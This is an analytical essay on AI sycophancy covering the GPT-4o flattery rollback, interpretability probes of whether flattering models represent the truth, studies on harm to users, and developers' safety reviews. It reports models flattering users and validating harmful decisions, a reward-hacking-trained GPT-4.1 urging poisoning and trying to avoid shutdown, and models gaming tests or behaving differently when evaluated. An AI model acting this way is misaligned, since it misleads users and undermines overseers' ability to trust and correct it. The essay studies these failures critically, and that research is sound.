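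The first promise addresses the decision that went wrong, because under it the testers' unease could have stopped the release. OpenAI didn't say whose judgment would count or how strong the unease would have to be. A test for sycophancy would also help prevent a repeat, but it would do little about the next unwanted behaviour that nobody has thought to test for, and OpenAI conceded that its evaluations would not catch everything. Writing a test for every behaviour the Model Spec asks for or forbids would be a broader remedy, but the company's promise to improve in this area did not go that far.

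None of OpenAI's promises ruled out using thumbs ratings as a reward signal. The company said it would revise how it collected and used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This could remove flattery that people tire of, but it wouldn't remove flattery they keep enjoying, because long-term satisfaction is still a measure of approval. More personalisation could also make it easier for a model to target exploitable users, as Williams and colleagues' models had done.

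### Bug, misaligned goal or clumsy flatterer

Early public reactions to the episode divided along lines that researchers had already drawn. Willison treated it as a product fault. He compared the 2 May statement to a good report on a service outage, except that this incident was "an AI personality bug". He thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the vibe checks, and he was pleased that users would finally get proper release notes. He also warned Goldman that people might make serious life decisions based on advice meant only to make them feel good.

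The facts fit his description quite well. The fault followed an identifiable set of changes, and OpenAI removed the worst of it within days by going back to an earlier model. But the rollback didn't show that OpenAI could train a model with the same improvements and without the flattery, which is what an ordinary bug fix would achieve. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a group on trustworthy AI at Stanford, told Goldman that fully addressing sycophancy would take substantial changes to how developers train models.

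Others used the language of alignment from the start. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reproduced a post from 27 April in which a user called the new GPT-4o "the most misaligned model released to date by anyone". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, found it concerning that the company had trained and released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". He also doubted that telling a model not to be sycophantic would solve the problem, because this might teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". In 2021, Cotra had the same worry about correcting models. VentureBeat reported that Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, also thought instructions a poor remedy, because system prompts were too blunt to control something as subtle as polite disagreement, and that she said OpenAI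 would rely more on changes in training.

By the summer, writers were using Cotra's description of hypothetical AI systems to define what ChatGPT had done. Georgetown Law's brief defined AI sycophancy as a model's tendency to "single-mindedly pursue" human approval, the phrase Cotra had used for dangerous future systems. Hill and Valentino-DeVries quoted the same words and traced the warning to 2021. The shared wording suggests a closer connection than the evidence supports. Cotra's sycophants falsify accounts and tamper with sensors to keep approval high, while GPT-4o praised users in a way that many of them noticed within two days.

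Georgetown Law's analysis also called the change in GPT-4o an example of reward hacking. This is right in the broad sense of the term but doubtful in the narrower one, since users who gave a thumbs-up to flattery may really have liked it. OpenAI didn't use the term in either of its statements. It called the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous", which implies that the model wrote praise it didn't believe. But the company offered no evidence about what the model represented internally, and the published examples can't show this. The episode therefore supports the view that models learn to exploit reward signals, but it provides almost no evidence of deception.

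Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, worried more about GPT-4o's successors than about GPT-4o itself. In a post that VentureBeat quoted, he wrote that people were talking about sycophancy because GPT-4o was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". He thought AI couldn't yet flatter skilfully enough to escape notice, but would "someday soon".

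Stewart's argument is hard to test, because fewer complaints could mean either less flattery or better flattery. Still, the history of GPT-4o gives it some support. The March version remained in use for weeks without a comparable outcry, although Altman later included it among the sycophantic versions. Users in the A/B tests mostly liked the April version too, so its flattery was already good enough for them. OpenAI's staff had to talk to the model themselves to notice what the test figures did not show.

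## Mid-2025 to 2026: What flattering models know, and whether flattery goes with worse conduct

Outsiders couldn't check OpenAI's suggestion that GPT-4o's praise was "disingenuous", because the company doesn't release the model's parameters. From mid-2025, several groups studied open-weight models, whose parameters are public, to learn whether a model that endorses a false claim still represents the truth internally. If it doesn't, the endorsement isn't deception. Other researchers asked whether models that learn to flatter, or to game a score in some other harmless way, go on to do worse things.

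### Reading and changing activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a classifier that takes these numbers as input. Researchers might train one to distinguish a few hundred true statements from a few hundred false ones, using the model's activations for each. If the probe can also classify statements that weren't in its training data, the activations carry information about truth.

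The simplest probe subtracts the average activation of one group from the average of the other:

w = mean(sycophantic answers) − mean(other answers)

The result is a direction, w, in the space of activations. In an invented example with two numbers instead of thousands, sycophantic answers average (3, 1) and other answers average (1, 1), so w is the difference, (2, 0). To score a new answer, the probe multiplies the answer's activations by w, number by number, and adds the results. An answer at (2.8, 5) scores 5.6 and one at (1.1, 5) scores 2.2, so the first looks more sycophantic.

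Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the model's activations as it writes. For example, adding −0.5w moves (2.8, 5) to (1.8, 5). If the model then flatters less, the direction affects the behaviour rather than merely correlating with it.

Researchers usually report a probe's quality as an AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A high score can mislead, because with thousands of numbers per example and only a few hundred examples, a probe can separate almost any two groups by chance. The probe may also pick up something other than truth, such as whether the answer matches the user's.

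### Where the user's opinion takes over

If a model works out the right answer and then abandons it, the user's answer should overtake the right one somewhere inside the network. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, looked for that point in seven models with about 7 billion parameters each. They asked multiple-choice exam questions with and without a line such as "I believe the right answer is B", which always named a wrong answer. With the line, the models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average. This overstates how often they gave up a correct answer, because it includes questions they would have got wrong anyway.

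The researchers then converted each layer's activations into the answer the model would give if it stopped there. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, no answer had a clear lead in the first ten. Around layers 16 to 19, the model began to favor the correct answer if the user had given no opinion, and the user's answer if they had.

They also copied activations from a run without the opinion into a run with it, which reduced sycophancy in Llama by 36%. But they did this at layer 32, where the activations already determine the answer almost entirely, so the result gives little evidence about where the change begins.

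With the opinion in the prompt, the model never developed a strong preference for the correct answer. This is the paper's most informative result, and it suggests that the model wasn't suppressing a truth it knew, although the paper's title implies that it was. On the strict definition of deception, this counts against calling the behaviour deceptive. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the method shows only which answer is ahead at each layer, and a model could represent a fact without leaning toward it as an answer.

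Models that write out their reasoning before answering show a similar gradual shift. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), probes that read only the prompt predicted sycophancy with 55 to 68% accuracy, described in the paper as close to chance. Their accuracy rose by 8 to 18 percentage points during the reasoning, so these models had mostly not settled on agreement by the end of the question. The paper suggests that the probes detect active suppression of the correct answer. But for its two Qwen models, a classifier given only the text of the reasoning did as well as the probes when the pull toward the user was weak, and only 3 to 5 points worse when it was strong. Most of what the probes detected in those models was therefore visible in the text.

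### Whether the model registers the error

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence that models distinguish true claims from false ones when they agree with a user. The study used only questions that a model answered correctly when asked neutrally. The user then made either a false claim, such as that 18 − 12 is 5, or a true one, such as that it is 6. If the model were only echoing the user, agreement with either claim should look the same internally. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, and in the middle layers a probe could distinguish the two kinds with an AUROC above 0.97.

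However, the researchers took these readings at the end of the sentence, after the model had written its answer. Deception requires the model to represent the truth while it is producing the false answer. A person who blurts out a wrong sum and then notices the mistake hasn't lied. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophancy relates to deception.

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) studied attention heads, the components that move information between different parts of a text, in twelve open-weight models from five developers, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Pandey took readings at the last token of the prompt, before the model had answered, and measured how much each head's output differed between prompts in which the user gave a wrong answer to a trivia question and prompts in which the user gave the right one. Pandey also compared each head's output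 on true and false statements about other subjects, with no user involved.

Largely the same heads responded in both cases. In Gemma-2-2B, the 15 heads that responded most to a mistaken user and the 15 that responded most to a false statement had 13 in common, when chance would produce about one. Across the twelve models, the median overlap was 67%. When Pandey silenced the shared heads in Gemma, its agreement with false claims rose from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy in judging statements without a user stayed about the same, at 70% compared with 69%. Pandey concluded that these models detect the user's error and agree anyway.

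This is good evidence that information about the error is available in time. It is weaker evidence about lying, because what Pandey calls the sycophancy measurement compares mistaken users with correct ones, so it detects that the user is wrong rather than that the model is flattering. Pandey's averages also combine prompts where the model gave in with those where it didn't, and Gemma usually didn't give in. Showing that a model knew better when it gave in would require examining only the cases where it did.

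Pandey uses "lying" for internal signals that distinguish true from false assertions, and makes no claim about intent. Another test came closer to the ordinary meaning because it explicitly instructed models to state a falsehood. In that test, the overlap with the sycophancy heads was smaller, at 40% or less in five of the seven models tested.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that sycophantic answers had much less in common with other falsehoods. They first recorded Llama 3.3 70B's answers to exam questions in science and mathematics. They then asked the questions again, adding a user who preferred a particular answer and had, for example, a doctorate in mathematics. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted this as sycophantic lying. Probes trained on plain facts, logic, fiction or ethics worked well on the other kinds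 of statement in that group, but did little better than chance on the sycophantic answers, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

A probe trained on all the kinds of statement together did well on every kind, including sycophancy. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence of a general truth direction that the narrower probes miss. They also suggest that the probe may only combine several narrower signals, rather than detect a single representation of falsehood. That would explain why steering along the general direction slightly worsened Llama 3.1 8B's preference for correct answers to factual questions.

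The two studies' results probably differ because they measured different things. Pandey's signal appears when the user's claim is false, whereas Ying and colleagues examined the model's own answer after it had adopted the user's. The model may detect that a claim is false but, after adopting it, no longer mark its own answer as false in the way it marks other falsehoods. That would fall short of deception, because the model would have the relevant information without representing itself as contradicting it. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

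Training on human demonstrations and preferences seems to widen the gap. Probes trained on facts detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 in the chat version. Ying and colleagues suggest this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The result also means a lie detector developed on ordinary falsehoods could miss most of a chatbot's flattery.

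*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) raises a technical objection to this line of work. It found no direction that reliably controlled whether two small models gave way to pushback. It also argues that none of the earlier steering studies it reviewed reported the check against chance patterns that their small samples require, or accounted for several test prompts sharing one question. Vennemeyer and colleagues did test their directions on held-out examples, which answers part of the criticism. The failure in two small models doesn't show that larger models lack such a direction, but it is a reason for other groups to try to replicate the earlier findings.

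### One trait or several

Sycophancy is simplest to treat as an alignment problem if it is a single disposition to please, since a finding about one form would then apply to the others. Vennemeyer and colleagues tested this by steering models along the direction for one behaviour and measuring how much the others changed. In Qwen3-30B, steering along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points on average, while the most affected other behaviour changed by 1.0 point. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering toward praise changed praise by 38.8 points and the other behaviours by at most 7.9 on average. The effects were smaller but still selective on harder questions, such as one about what lies beneath Denver Airport in which the user suggests a secret military base.

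Agreement with opinions also seems to differ from agreement with false facts. Pandey found that some of the same heads were active when models agreed with users on contested questions, but the direction they wrote to was almost unrelated to the one for agreement with false facts (cosine similarity below 0.14). *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that steering each form with its own direction and strength controlled the behaviour better than steering both with a single direction.

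Earlier researchers had steered "sycophancy" as a single behaviour. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a direction built from a mixture of behaviours overlaps with all of them, so steering along it can shift several at once even when they are separable.

A developer who reduces a model's agreement with false claims may therefore not reduce the kind of praise that GPT-4o's users complained about. The results are weaker evidence against a common origin, because raters who enjoy both agreement and praise can reward both during the same training. The experiments also did not cover emotional validation, the form of sycophancy most relevant to vulnerable users. Vennemeyer and colleagues made their praise examples by adding compliments to prepared answers, and had no test of naturally occurring praise to compare them with.

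### From flattery to worse conduct

Traits that are separable can still increase together. Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) examined sycophancy, hallucination and a trait the researchers called "evil", meaning a desire to harm and manipulate people. They built a direction for each trait by comparing a model's average activations under opposing instructions, such as to flatter the user or to be candid. They then trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on many small datasets. Some datasets were written to bring out one of the traits, and others contained errors such as wrong medical advice or flawed mathematics.

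Models showed a trait more strongly the further training had moved them along that trait's direction, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. Movement along the other traits' directions predicted the trait less well, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.86. So the traits were distinct, but training that made a model worse in one respect often made it worse in others. This doesn't show that sycophancy caused the other two traits, since bad training data could have raised all three.

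In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether harmless misconduct leads to worse. They wrote over a thousand examples of an assistant gaming the grading of small tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function, and trained four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to imitate them. The models then gamed scores in new settings and, when they could choose, preferred graders who knew less. GPT-4.1 also fantasised about establishing a dictatorship, encouraged users to poison their husbands and tried to avoid being shut down.

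The preference for ignorant graders resembles Cotra's worry about sycophants, which do best when nobody can check their work. But the researchers trained the models to imitate gaming, so GPT-4.1 may have learned to play a character who cheats rather than discovered through training that cheating is rewarded. They called the evidence preliminary and said it should be tested with more realistic training.

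In November 2025, Anthropic ran a more realistic test using coding tasks from its own production training. A model that learned to cheat on these tasks went on to misbehave in broader ways it hadn't been trained to. This is stronger evidence that reward hacking can spread, but the model started by cheating, not by flattering users.

That difference could matter because making a failing program look correct plainly breaks the rules of the task, whereas people often praise mediocre poems out of politeness. If misconduct spreads because the model comes to represent itself as a cheat, flattery might spread it less, but this is a conjecture that these experiments don't settle.

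Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking describes a mechanism that could link flattery to worse conduct. A model rewarded for shortcuts learns to treat its evaluator as separate from the task, and may then manipulate the evaluator in more serious ways, such as hiding its intentions. Flattery fits the first step, since it appeals to the evaluator's tastes. But Wang and colleagues were interpreting other groups' experiments and didn't test the mechanism themselves. A model can also be sycophantic without representing an evaluator, as base models probably are.

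The 2024 Anthropic experiment, in which models trained on mild gaming such as flattery only rarely went on to more serious forms, remains the closest test of whether flattery itself leads to worse conduct. The newer studies started from other misconduct or measured several traits at once. Ying and colleagues' results suggest that flattery and worse conduct are somewhat distinct. Their probes, trained on ordinary true and false statements, worked on some tests of goal-directed deception, including insider trading and deliberate underperformance, but almost failed on sycophancy. If sycophancy were an early form of such deception, probes that detected the later form should have done better on sycophancy. This comparison comes from one group and mainly from one model.

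### Reducing sycophancy without removing it

Developers can now make models much less likely to agree with false claims. Pandey compared Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, which has the same pretrained base but newer post-training. The study also trained two smaller models on 1,000 pairs of trivia answers, where the preferred answer in each pair corrected the user. The table shows how often each model agreed with a mistaken user and what happened to the internal signal that responds to errors.

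| Model | Change in training | Agreement before | Agreement after | Internal signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Meta's update from 3.1 to 3.3 | 39% | 3.5% | Shared heads went from 57 to 51 of the top 72 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1,000 anti-sycophancy pairs | 28% | 2% | Probe results almost unchanged |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1,000 anti-sycophancy pairs | 52% | 28% | Probe results almost unchanged |

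Pandey concludes that training masks the circuit behind sycophancy without removing it. The surviving signal registers the user's mistake, and a good assistant needs that signal. It also survived in Zephyr, a model another team made from Mistral 7B by training on preferences, where sycophancy rose to 3.6 times its earlier rate. Pandey's wording suggests that a tendency to flatter remains and could return, but this signal stays the same whether flattery rises or falls, so it can't be that tendency.

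Training seems to change how much the model's answer depends on the signal. When Pandey removed the sycophancy direction from the activations, agreement rose by 10.5 points in Llama 3.1 and by 27 points in Llama 3.3. The newer model therefore relied more on the signal to resist the user. This is a better use of what it represents, though someone with access to the parameters could undo part of the improvement. Pandey also warns that some prompts might restore the old behaviour. Each test was a single exchange, so the study didn't test whether sustained pressure would do so.

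Other methods reduce sycophancy less directly. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* describes an experiment in which steering models toward a doubtful or scrutinising persona reduced sycophancy 68 to 98% as much as steering with a direction built specifically for sycophancy. Accuracy held up when the user was right, so the models hadn't simply begun to contradict everyone. The doubt direction was mostly unrelated to the sycophancy direction. A model can therefore become less sycophantic by becoming more sceptical, while whatever originally made it sycophantic remains.

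Researchers have also used internal directions to shape models during training. *Persona Vectors* proposed steering a model toward an unwanted trait while it learned from flawed data, so that training would be less likely to make the trait permanent. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a method called Reliance Shaping, whose results depend on how well the chosen direction represents the behaviour. The study compared three directions for sycophancy, built from answers in which a model kept or gave up its choice on an exam question. The most effective came from answers in which the model also said it was giving in or holding firm, with phrases such as "You're right, I apologize for the mistake."

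That direction also kept the steered text the most coherent, but it may capture giving way, or partly the language people use when they give way. If it captures the language, a model trained against it could stop apologising and still change its answer. To find out, a researcher would have to check whether the training also reduces cases where the model adopts the user's view without comment.

Press coverage tends to focus on visible flattery. In October 2026, Coirault reported on the French technology site Clubic that researchers had managed to curb the tendency to flatter, giving the example of chatbots that begin their answers with "excellent question" (*IA : pourquoi les chatbots nous donnent-ils raison même quand nous avons tort ?*). Users will notice if that phrase disappears, but its absence wouldn't show whether the model had become more willing to tell them when a question rests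 on a mistake.

Reducing sycophancy in English may also not reduce it in other languages. Shah, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested six models with 7 to 24 billion parameters in 38 languages. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to two prepared replies, one validating the user's premise and one declining to. Sycophancy was much higher in languages with little training data. In the worst cases, models favoured the validating reply to harmful prompts over 70% of the time in languages such as Khmer and Lao.

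Some of that rise may reflect poor comprehension. A model that understood neither reply would still choose the validating one about half the time, and more often if that reply's wording was more familiar. But one model, Sarvam-M, did better in the languages its developers had specialised in and failed badly in others, which suggests that protection against sycophancy depends on what the training covered. Shah and colleagues didn't test any method of reducing sycophancy. Pandey's anti-sycophancy training used only trivia questions, so the fall from 28% to 2% doesn't show how the same model would answer in Khmer, or when a user asks whether to stop taking medication.

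## 2025–2026: Harm to users and the new place of sycophancy in safety reviews

Sycophancy became more prominent in safety work during 2025 and 2026, although experiments on models' internals had not settled whether a flattering model represents the truth or whether flattery leads to worse conduct. One reason was harm to users, since flattery can encourage bad decisions and confirm delusions. Sycophancy was also evidence of misalignment, since a model that flatters people against its developer's wishes has learned something the developer didn't intend.

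Harm to users and misalignment are separate reasons to worry about sycophancy, and they need different evidence. Researchers have to study people to show harm, which would count even if the model did exactly what its developer wanted. Showing misalignment requires studying the model, and a flattering answer could be a symptom even if no user took it seriously. Companies, regulators and official reports often don't make clear which of the two they mean by "sycophancy".

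### How often models approve

The fullest study of harm appeared in the journal Science in March 2026. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done or planned to do, and then tested what such approval did to people. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The researchers ran them between March and August 2025, so the figures describe models that developers have since replaced. They used three sets of prompts:

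- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each paired with an answer from Reddit users or a professional columnist
- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask if they were in the wrong, limited to posts where the forum's verdict was that they were
- 6,560 statements in which people mention something harmful they have done or might do, such as adding a former supervisor's signature to a document

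GPT-4o classified each reply to the advice requests and harmful statements as endorsing the user's action, objecting to it, endorsing it only by implication, or doing none of these. Two trained students who checked the classifications agreed with each other 84% of the time on clear endorsements and objections, but only about half the time across all four groups. The researchers therefore dropped the implicit and neutral replies. The endorsement rate is the share of the remaining replies that endorsed the user's action.

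The models judged the forum posters not at fault in 51% of cases on average. They endorsed the actions described in the harmful statements 47% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 22% for Alibaba's Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek.

The models cleared about half the forum posters, as a model choosing verdicts at random would have. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, and the models had to give a bare verdict, so every mistake counted as flattery. When the researchers let the models answer freely, the rate was 56%. These numbers show that models often disagree with Reddit users, but the evidence that they favor the person asking comes mainly from the advice requests, where their answers could be compared with people's answers to the same questions.

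### What "49% more often" means

The best-known result is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Taken literally, this is a relative increase, so if humans endorsed 39% of actions, models would endorse about 58%.

The counts for each model, in the preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title, rule out that reading. On the advice requests, the human answers endorsed the user's action 39.1% of the time, and the models did so between 77% and 94% of the time, averaging about 87%. The models' average is 48 percentage points above the human rate, and more than twice as high.

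The Science paper doesn't explain how 48 became 49. The 49 may be the average of 48, 51 and 47, which is 48.7. If so, only one of the three numbers behind it compares models with a measured human rate. The researchers selected forum posts that the forum had condemned, so human approval of those posts is zero, and they collected no human answers to the harmful statements.

The endorsement rate also leaves out most of the models' replies to the advice requests. The researchers excluded between 57% and 86% of each model's replies as implicit or neutral, along with 68% of the human answers. The preprint's counts allow those replies to be included, and the last two columns of the table show percentages of all replies.

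| Who answered | Endorsement rate | Explicitly endorsed | Explicitly objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 39.1 | 12.3 | 19.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 78.5 | 18.3 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.6 | 27.6 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4o | 91.3 | 19.4 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 90.9 | 39.3 | 3.9 |
| Average of 11 models | 87.4 | 25.0 | 3.3 |

Measured this way, the models explicitly endorsed users about twice as often as people did, though Mistral 7B and Qwen hardly differed from people. The gap was wider for objections, with people telling the person asking that they were wrong in about one answer in five and the models doing so in about one in thirty. The study's main conclusion therefore still holds, but it has as much to do with the models' lack of criticism as with their praise.

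The harmful statements look less alarming under the same calculation. The models explicitly endorsed about 10% of them and took no clear position in most other replies. The researchers argue, plausibly, that a neutral reply to someone describing a harmful plan can work as approval. But they couldn't measure this reliably because their checkers disagreed about which replies were neutral.

### What approval did to people

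Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas adapted from the Reddit forum. They read a reply that either approved of their conduct or told them they were in the wrong, and then wrote a message to the other person in the story. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model had hidden instructions to treat their conduct as either reasonable or unreasonable.

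All participants then used seven-point scales to rate how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table shows the difference in average ratings between those who had received approval and those who had received criticism.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
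| Imagined dilemma, reply attributed to AI or human | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The messages showed the same effect. People who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault in 75% of their messages, compared with 50% for people who had read approval. Neither a warm tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI made a significant difference to these judgments, although people trusted a reply less when they believed an AI, rather than a person, had written it. Labelling replies as AI-written is therefore unlikely to protect people.

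In an exploratory analysis of the live conversations, the researchers also found that the approving model rarely asked people to consider the other person's point of view, which the critical model did far more often. This suggests that flattery may work partly by leaving the other person out of the conversation.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition. They instructed the comparison model to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiments therefore can't show how much of each difference came from approval making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more contrite. The approving model is the realistic one, however, since GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users at rates close to its own when the researchers gave them the same conversations without special instructions.

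The people who lost interest in apologising may also not all have been making a mistake. For the live conversations, the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party, in which either side might have a case. They asked about intentions only once, right after the conversation, and didn't check whether anyone later apologised. The study is good evidence that one flattering conversation can shift how people judge their own conduct in ordinary disputes. How long the shift lasts and how months of such conversations affect people are still unknown.

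### How users' preference returns to training

Participants rated the flattering model's answers 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Some called it "objective" or "fair". In the preprint's analysis of the live conversations, participants described the flattering and critical models this way about equally often.

Cheng and colleagues argue that this preference feeds back into models in two ways, because companies train on users' satisfaction and profit from their engagement. A developer that stopped training on thumbs-up ratings could therefore still select for flattery when deciding which version to release.

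In the live conversations, people rated the approving model's answers 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale than the critical model's. The margin of error implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points for individual ratings. By a rough calculation that assumes the ratings followed a bell curve, a random person from the approving group would give a higher rating than a random person from the critical group about 59% of the time. That preference is stronger than the one in the earlier invented example, which reinforcement learning turned into a strong habit of flattery.

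However, people in the study were choosing between approval and condemnation. Their preference for a flatterer may be much smaller when the alternative is a tactful adviser who says "you were partly in the wrong", and developers would care most about that comparison. The researchers also didn't train a model on these ratings, so their claim that training on user satisfaction has probably already made models more flattering is an inference, although OpenAI's account of its thumbs-up signal supports it.

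They argue that if users reward flattery and companies profit from it, the market won't correct the problem, so they want regulators to recognise sycophancy as a distinct category of harm and require behavioural audits before release. They call sycophancy "a societal risk to people's self-perceptions and interpersonal relationships". Their argument is about harm to users and doesn't depend on whether the model is misaligned.

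### Lawsuits and letters

The legal cases concern much graver harm to users. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that he had misused the product. Seven more suits filed in November alleged that the company had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

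In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies about sycophantic and delusional answers. They warned that such answers might break state law, and asked for safety tests before release and independent audits. In June 2026, 42 states went further and served OpenAI with a subpoena, which, unlike the letter, legally requires a response.

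These documents contain allegations, which the Science study neither confirms nor refutes. Cheng and colleagues mention reported links between sycophantic AI and suicide as background, but for ethical reasons they tested low-stakes quarrels. To win, a plaintiff would normally have to show that the model's responses contributed to a particular death, and an average across 800 volunteers cannot establish that. What OpenAI's staff knew before the release may matter as much in court, and the company's internal records would be better evidence of that than any experiment.

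### Where developers put their tests

OpenAI promised in May 2025 to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, and it reported results in August with the launch of GPT-5. It said the share of sycophantic replies to prompts designed to elicit flattery had fallen from 14.5% for GPT-4o to under 6% for GPT-5. In early tests with real users, the company found sycophancy 69% less common in replies to free users and 75% less common in replies to paying users. OpenAI had scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training.

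That directly corrects a reward that favours flattery, but it is also the kind of correction Cotra worried about, because a model trained against a flattery detector loses the flattery that the detector recognises and may keep the rest. Sampling ordinary conversations helps somewhat, since real users ask things that test designers don't think of, but the result still depends on how flattery is judged.

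Cheng and colleagues' figures show how much depends on that judgment. GPT-5 and GPT-4o had almost the same endorsement rate on the advice requests, about 91%, but as a share of all replies, GPT-5 explicitly endorsed the user about twice as often. The comparison isn't exact, because the study used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and some of the users GPT-5 endorsed presumably deserved it. But a company can truthfully report a large fall in sycophancy while its new model approves of people's conduct as readily as the old one.

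Anthropic and OpenAI also tested each other's models that summer. In its check for misalignment, Anthropic tested for sycophancy alongside self-preservation, cooperation with human misuse and the ability to undermine oversight. It reported some sycophancy in every model, including its own, except OpenAI's o3. In the worst cases, models validated harmful decisions by simulated users who appeared delusional. OpenAI's half of the exercise covered jailbreaks, hallucination, scheming and whether models put a developer's instructions above a user's, but not sycophancy.

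Anthropic's system cards since then show both reasons to test for sycophancy, as a danger to the user and as a symptom of a problem in the model. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic described an alignment assessment that investigated "sycophancy, sabotage capability, evaluation awareness, and many other factors". Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In the summary of the Claude Opus 4.6 card, from February 2026, Anthropic named reward hacking alongside sabotage and evaluation awareness, and listed evaluations of users' wellbeing as a separate group. Sycophancy could reasonably belong in either group, and because both cards give only examples, its omission from the later list doesn't mean that Anthropic had stopped testing for it.

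Being on the same list as sabotage doesn't make sycophancy equally serious. Anthropic's alignment assessments rely heavily on automated audits, in which one AI model invents users and situations and another scores how the tested model behaves. These audits can check many behaviours with little extra work, so companies can include a mild fault because they are already looking for serious ones. The list alone can't show whether models that score high for sycophancy also tend to score high for sabotage, which would be evidence of a link.

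In June 2026, Anthropic reported that sycophancy had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but expressed a reservation about "wet blanket" responses, a phrase usually used for someone who dampens other people's enthusiasm. Training against flattery risks producing such responses, and a test that measures only flattery would miss them. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic in July called its most aligned model to date on its automated audit, may have a related fault. In Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's multiple-choice test, it yielded less than Sonnet 5 did, both to users and to reliable sources. The audit and the test measure different things, and neither is enough on its own to show whether a user should trust the model's advice.

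OpenAI described the alignment of its own flagship model mostly in terms of the model's actions. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, published with the model in September 2026, called Astra better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cited a new suite of evaluations in which Astra was stronger at respecting safety and security boundaries and at staying within its authorized scope. This emphasis makes sense because an agent that can run code and use websites can do damage without flattering anyone.

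*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, bluntly objected that both companies were wrong to make broad claims about alignment from numerical results on everyday tasks. The objection applies especially to sycophancy tests, which mostly consist of everyday conversations. A low score shows that a model rarely flatters people in such conversations, but it is weak evidence of how the same model behaves when it has valuable access and nobody is watching.

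A low sycophancy score may also overstate how well a model behaves in ordinary use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that recognised a sycophancy test could answer candidly during the test and flatter users elsewhere. This problem affects OpenAI's measurements with real users less than it affects tests with prepared prompts.

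### An official category that doesn't quite fit

The International AI Safety Report is the closest governments have come to a shared scientific account of AI risk. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, with advice from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They group sycophancy with the exploitation of emotions as a subtle form of manipulation, and discuss influence and manipulation in the chapter on malicious use.

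Malicious use normally involves someone with bad intentions, such as a fraudster, a propagandist, or a company or government that deliberately builds a flattering chatbot to change people's opinions. The GPT-4o update doesn't fit this category, because OpenAI wasn't trying to manipulate anyone and withdrew it when users complained.

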